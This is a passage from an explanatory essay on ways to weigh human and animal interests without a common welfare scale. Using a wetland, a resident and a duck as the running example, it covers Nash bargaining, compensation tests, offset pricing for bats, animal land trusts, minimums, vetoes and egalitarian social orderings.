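If the town doubts that any common scale for residents and ducks is accurate enough to use, it could instead rely on bargaining, compensation, property rights or vetoes. In their simplest forms, these require the town to know only how the options compare for the resident and, separately, for the duck.

### Bargaining between representatives

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for two parties who can both gain from an agreement. The disagreement point is what each of them gets if they fail to agree. The parties set aside any option that leaves one of them worse off than that, and choose the option x with the largest product of gains:

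(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂)

Here u₁(x) and u₂(x) are the parties' utilities for x, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point.

Suppose the resident bargains with the duck's trustee. If they fail to agree, the county will drain the site and build a depot on it. The resident then can't build and the duck loses its home, so each gets 0, the bottom of its own scale, and the disagreement point is (0, 0).

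| | A: drain | B: flood seasonally | C: leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident's gain | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Duck's gain | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Product | 0 | 18 | 0 |

B wins. Tripling the duck's utilities changes the products to 0, 54 and 0, so B still wins. Adding a constant to the duck's utilities doesn't change the products, because its utility at the disagreement point rises by the same amount.

If the parties can also agree on lotteries between options, Nash's rule is the only one that meets four conditions. No available option is better for both parties than the one chosen. The units used to measure each party's utility don't affect the choice. Parties in interchangeable positions gain equally. Removing a losing option doesn't change the winner. The last condition prevents one of the problems with giving every agent an equal range, where adding a rubbish tip to the agenda changed the winner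 from B to C. The tip is worse for the resident than no agreement, so Nash's rule excludes it.

Maximising the product also favours sharing. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) compares giving one agent 101 and another 0 with giving each of them 50. A rule that adds up utilities would select the first option, but Nash's rule selects the equal split because its product is 2,500 rather than 0.

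Nash's rule still trades one party's gains against the other's. Near B, it treats a 1% rise in one party's gain as balancing a 1% fall in the other's. That is 0.06 units for the resident and 0.03 for the duck, so one of the duck's units counts as much as two of the resident's. But this rate comes entirely from the disagreement point, not from how much either of them feels. A duck that hardly minded losing the wetland would get the same result as one that suffered terribly, as long as their utilities were in the same proportions.

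The outcome therefore depends heavily on the disagreement point. If failure to agree means draining the wetland, the resident already has 10 and would lose 4 under B and 10 under C, so A stands. If failure means leaving the wetland alone, the duck already has its best outcome and would lose 1 under B, so C stands. Suppose instead that failure means the town builds the rubbish tip, which the resident rates at −20 and the duck at 0. The products are then 0 for A, 26 × 3 = 78 for B and 20 × 4 = 80 for C. C wins because the resident is so afraid of the tip that almost any agreement is a large gain. A councillor who wants the wetland left alone could get that result by making the tip the consequence of disagreement.

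The result also depends on the number of parties. If a second resident with the same utilities joins the last negotiation as a separate party, the products become 26 × 26 × 3 = 2,028 for B and 20 × 20 × 4 = 1,600 for C, and B wins. But a single trustee counts as one party whether it represents one duck or a hundred. The town avoids comparing feelings, but it has to decide who counts as a party and what happens if the talks fail.

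The parties can sometimes escape a bad disagreement point if they have something to trade. Suppose failing to agree means leaving the wetland alone, and the resident offers to build nesting islands that foxes can't reach. If the islands raise the duck's utility for seasonal flooding from 3 to 5, the resident gains 6 and the duck gains 1 compared with C.

### Compensation tests

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Few public projects qualify, since a new road or airport nearly always harms someone. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, which a project passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay. Cost-benefit analysis usually relies on this test. Economists estimate how much each person would pay to prevent a harm, or how much compensation they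 would need to accept it, so they only have to compare two situations for the same person.

Davidson (2025), in *Incorporating Animal Welfare into Cost–Benefit Analysis*, proposes treating animals such as ducks like small children, who also can't pay to avoid a harm or name a price for accepting it. A one-year-old has no income and would pay nothing to avoid a risk, but could still need compensation for it. Davidson considers compensation the right measure because the child has a right not to be harmed. The analyst finds the cheapest way to make up for the harm to that same child, such as reducing another danger by an equal amount, and uses its cost as the value of the harm.

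The amount the parents would pay is a different quantity, since it measures what the child's safety is worth to them. It still indirectly affects the value given to the child's safety. Careful parents have already taken the cheap precautions, so any further improvement is expensive and the value is high. In a very poor home, cheap improvements are still available, so the value is lower.

The same reasoning gives an uncomfortable result for adults. In Davidson's example, a company can spend €8 million to prevent either one death at a factory in a rich country or five deaths at a factory in a poor one. Saving one more life costs €10 million in the rich country but €1 million in the poor one, where health care and clean water are scarce. Under the test, the company should save the one life, because the workers in the rich country could then pay €5 million to those in the poor country, who could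 use it to save five lives outside the factory. In practice, nobody is likely to send the money. Davidson defends the valuation and attributes the injustice to inequality and the missing payment.

### A wind farm and its bats

For animals, Davidson describes four steps:

1. Choose a unit of harm, such as one bat death.
2. List everything that could prevent or offset the same harm.
3. Estimate how much each measure costs and how much it achieves.
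4. Start with the cheapest measure and continue until the whole harm is offset. The cost per unit of the last measure needed is the value of one unit of harm.

Suppose a new wind farm would kill 40 bats a year out of a large local population, and three measures are available (all numbers are invented).

| Measure | Bats saved per year | Cost per bat |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting old trees where bats roost | 15 | €200 |
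| Painting the blades black at an older wind farm | 15 | €600 |
| Stopping the older wind farm on calm, warm nights | 30 | €1,500 |

Offsetting 40 deaths takes all of the first two measures and a third of the last one. This puts the total harm at €60,000 a year, or €1,500 per death. The wind farm passes the test if its other benefits exceed its other costs by €100,000 a year, but fails if they exceed them by only €50,000.

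The second result is odd because offsetting all 40 deaths would cost only €3,000 + €9,000 + €15,000 = €27,000, leaving the developer with €23,000. Valuing every death at the cost of the last measure overstates the compensation needed when the harm is large enough to use up the cheaper measures. With 10 deaths, the trees alone would be enough, and both methods would give €2,000.

Real measures may cost much more. Davidson cites an estimate that offsetting one bat death through habitat costs about $13,000 on average, and probably between $6,000 and $20,000. He also calculates a value of more than $200,000 per tiger, based on a cost of $80 million a year to protect 4,435 tigers and a lifespan of 10 to 15 years. But this is an average cost, and his method needs the cost of saving one more tiger, which could be quite different.

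Under this method, the value of an animal's life depends on how much people already do for its species. If nobody has protected bats, cheap ways to protect them remain, so a bat's life gets a low value. The method therefore assigns a low cost to the harm a developer does to neglected animals, although helping them is also cheap.

Davidson also changes the method slightly for animals. Compensation for a child must benefit that child, but for bats he requires only a comparable benefit to the same species. Protecting trees could make up for the added risk to bats that use both the trees and the wind farm site, but it does nothing for a bat that never roosts in them and dies at the wind farm. For such bats, the method balances one bat's loss against another's gain. Comparisons within a species are fairly safe, but the method does not completely avoid comparing minds.

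### Certain harms and unpaid compensation

Davidson would use prices only for small changes in risk. When miners are trapped underground, nobody decides whether a rescue is worth its cost based on how much extra pay the miners accepted for a slightly riskier job. Some harms are also impossible to offset. EU rules in some cases allow up to 19 broiler chickens per square metre, and Davidson doubts that better food or equipment could make up for such crowding.

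He suggests that an analyst could get round this by asking what improvements would compensate a free-range chicken for a one-in-a-thousand chance of moving to the crowded shed. These might include a block to peck at or wind chimes that reduce pecking between birds. If improvements worth two cents were enough, the analyst would value the full harm at €20. But a chicken can't weigh wind chimes against a small risk, so the analyst has to guess, and multiplying by a thousand also multiplies the error. In the wetland, the method might suit a new footpath that slightly raises the chance of a dog finding a nest, but not draining, which would certainly destroy the duck's home.

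Davidson doubts that animals will receive the compensation, even when gains and losses are measured correctly. If a billionaire gains €1,000 from a project and a poor person loses €900, the project passes the test, but total welfare has very probably fallen unless the billionaire compensates the poor person. Defenders of the test reply that richer societies can spend more on helping everyone, so losers tend to benefit in the end. Davidson thinks this defence fails for animals as long as governments don't give their welfare equal consideration.

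The town has two ways to be sure that welfare rises. It can offset the harm, in which case it doesn't need a price for it, or it can compare the welfare of humans and animals directly, which Davidson's method is meant to avoid. Davidson still thinks a price is useful without compensation, because it gives developers a reason to choose turbines that kill fewer bats. He is right if the alternative is to set the price of dead bats at zero. But a town that distrusts common scales would do better to require the developer to carry out the offset and check that it works.

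### Budgets and land for animals

If a trustee held money or land for animals, nobody would have to estimate hypothetical compensation, because the trustee could refuse an offer that was too low. Dusel and Wieck describe an ideal "interspecies market" in which animals would have their own income and compete with humans for what they want. The phrase comes from Keeler's *A Modest Proposal for the Extension of Nonmarket Valuation Methods* (2016), which reports measuring the preferences of Chinook salmon and finding trades that would benefit both the fish and California's farms and hydropower companies. The title echoes Jonathan Swift's satire about eating children, and the claim that these techniques are as valid for fish as for humans may be a joke about the techniques. Even so, a trustee could pay a dam operator to release more water in the weeks when salmon migrate, and could accept payment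 for a lower flow when few fish are in the river.

Without trustees, animals have little to bargain with. *Does trade with animals remedy market failure?* (Marginal Revolution, 2005) notes that a pet owner can enforce an implicit deal by getting rid of an animal that behaves badly. But a farm animal can hardly signal that it would make a docile pet, and households have limited room for pets. The post concludes that such trade would not solve most of the problems, such as having too many animals on farms.

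Dusel and Wieck describe a way to price what an animal wants by multiplying the amount of feed it gives up for it in experiments by the feed's market price. If a duck gives up 50 grams of grain a day for access to a pool, and grain costs €0.40 a kilogram, the pool is worth two cents a day. If a bad harvest doubles the price of grain, that value rises to four cents, although the duck wants the pool no more than before. Davidson rejects such prices because animals and humans do not trade with each other. A trustee with a budget could still use the experiments to buy the duck what it wants most for the money.

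In *Animal Property Rights*, Bradshaw (2018) proposes that animals own land through trusts. She credits John Hadley with the philosophical case for such rights and works out how they could fit into American law. Each trust would cover all the animals in an ecosystem, and its human trustees would have a legal duty to look after the animals' long-term well-being. Trustees could sell land, but only under rules that kept the animals protected. A central body of biologists would set standards for the trusts. Congress could start by transferring to the trusts public land in the western United States that the government already manages for wildlife.

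Ownership would change the disagreement point. If a trust owned the wetland, it would stay as it was unless the two sides agreed, so the resident would have to offer something better for the ducks, such as paying for a larger marsh nearby. The trustee would only have to compare two homes for the same ducks. If the resident owned the wetland instead, the trustee would have to buy it. With a budget of €10,000, the trustee could not match the €200,000 the resident expected to make from building, however much the ducks stood to lose.

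Bidding therefore avoids comparing minds only after somebody has decided how much land or money animals should have, and that seems hard to decide fairly without some view of how much their welfare matters. Bradshaw refers to the biologist E. O. Wilson's proposal to set aside half the Earth's land for nature, but that figure is meant to prevent extinctions. A trust for a whole ecosystem would face the same conflicts between beneficiaries as a single trustee for all animals. Bradshaw also acknowledges that land ownership would do little for farm animals or caged primates.

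### Protected minimums

Another approach is to guarantee each agent a minimum and rule out every option that gives any agent less. The town can define each minimum separately, for example as food and a dry nest for the duck and a usable garden for the resident. If the duck must get at least 3 on its own scale and the resident at least 5 on theirs, the duck's minimum rules out A and the resident's rules out C, leaving only B.

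If the duck's minimum is 4, however, no option meets both minimums, so the town has to leave one unmet. Choosing the less serious shortfall would mean comparing the duck with the resident again. The town could rank the minimums in advance, for example by putting survival before property, but that ranking is also a judgment about which losses matter more.

Minimums can prevent large benefits to others even when they don't conflict with each other. A strict minimum for one duck would block a flood barrier that protected a hundred houses, unless the town could find the duck an equally good home elsewhere. A minimum also doesn't help a duck that is just above the line. Dusel and Wieck note that such limits work like rights, just as the right to life protects people from fatal medical experiments even if the results would cure cancer. Critics object that the same loss then counts differently depending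 on who suffers it, since the law forbids killing humans for food but not animals. This objection is stronger against giving different agents different rights than against minimums themselves.

According to one study that Dusel and Wieck reviewed, an economist could represent a ban on killing animals as an extra cost, much like a fine. That makes the ban easier to include in a cost-benefit analysis, but a large enough benefit can then outweigh it, so the ban no longer guarantees that animals won't be killed.

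### Vetoes

A veto lets an agent or its trustee block a change. If everyone has one, the present situation continues until someone proposes a change that all accept. No decision can make anyone worse off, but an agent who is already badly off may stay that way, because those who benefit from the present situation can refuse to change it.

Vetoes can even block a change that everybody wants. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) examines rules under which society may rank certain options above others only with everyone's consent. Suppose the town, to protect its wetland, may rank a lower water level above a higher one only if both the resident and the duck's trustee agree. Their preferences are as follows:

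| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Low | High | Medium |
| Duck | Medium | Low | High |

The resident likes a dry path (low water) best, but prefers a lake (high) to a muddy pool full of mosquitoes (medium). The duck feeds in shallow water and gets little benefit from a deep lake. The resident objects to ranking medium above high, so high must rank at least as well as medium. The duck's trustee objects to ranking low above medium, so medium must rank at least as well as low. High therefore ranks at least as well as low, although the resident and the duck both prefer low to high.

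This resembles the clash that Amartya Sen found between private rights and unanimous preferences. *Single-crossing dominance* resolves the clash by respecting unanimous preferences only under certain conditions. The town could do the same, but it would have to tell the resident and the trustee that, to keep its vetoes consistent, it will sometimes reject a change they both want.

### Equality among humans and the welfare of other species

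A similar clash arises when a town cares about equality among people. In *Fair Social Ordering, Egalitarianism, and Animal Welfare*, Fleurbaey and Van der Linden (2021) study economies in which humans consume one private good and one public good that represents the welfare of other species. They show that a social evaluator cannot both be egalitarian towards humans and always respect their unanimous preferences.

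An example shows how this can happen. Ann would give up 6 units of her own consumption to raise the welfare of other species from low to high, and Ben would give up 1. The table shows their consumption in four situations.

| | Low animal welfare | High animal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| First distribution | Ann 10, Ben 6 | Ann 4, Ben 5 |
| Second distribution | Ann 9, Ben 7 | Ann 3, Ben 6 |

Within each row, Ann and Ben are both indifferent between low and high animal welfare, because each loses exactly as much consumption as they would willingly give up for high welfare. If the town respects their indifference, it must be indifferent too. But the second distribution is more equal when animal welfare is low, and the first is more equal when it is high. An egalitarian town would therefore have to prefer each distribution to the other.

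Fleurbaey and Van der Linden propose respecting unanimous preferences only when this does not lower the welfare of other species. In the example, the town can treat high animal welfare as better even though Ann and Ben are indifferent. From best to worst, it can rank the first distribution with high animal welfare, the second with high welfare, the second with low welfare, and the first with low welfare. This ranking satisfies equality in both columns.

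The solution has a surprising consequence. Fleurbaey and Van der Linden find that egalitarianism and respect for unanimity together imply a form of dictatorship by the humans who care most about other species. Suppose the town is so egalitarian that it would take almost everything from a rich person to give a poor person slightly more. Then it must prefer each of these situations to the next:

1. Ann 5, Ben 5, high animal welfare
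2. Ann 4.9, Ben 1,000, high animal welfare
3. Ann 10.5, Ben 999, low animal welfare
4. Ann 10, Ben 10, low animal welfare

The first beats the second because Ann is slightly better off and the town cares little about Ben's fortune. Ann and Ben both prefer the second to the third, and the third to the fourth. The town must therefore follow Ann's preference for the first over the fourth, although Ben would lose 5 units for something he values at 1.

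The dictator can be a combination of several people's preferences. In a 2020 online appendix, Fleurbaey and Van der Linden call a preference less "speciesist" if it gives up more private consumption for the welfare of other species. Ann might give up more than Ben when both are rich but less when both are poor. Fleurbaey and Van der Linden prove that the two preferences can still be combined into one that follows whichever person would give up more in each situation.

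This result gives animals some protection even from a unanimous human vote, but no direct say. Dusel and Wieck classify the approach as one that counts animals only through human altruism. When everyone wants to lower animal welfare, the restriction on unanimity stops their agreement from settling the matter, but it does not by itself require the town to refuse. The model also represents the welfare of all other species by a single quantity. To measure that quantity in a real wetland, somebody would have to decide how much a gain for the foxes makes up for a loss to the ducks.
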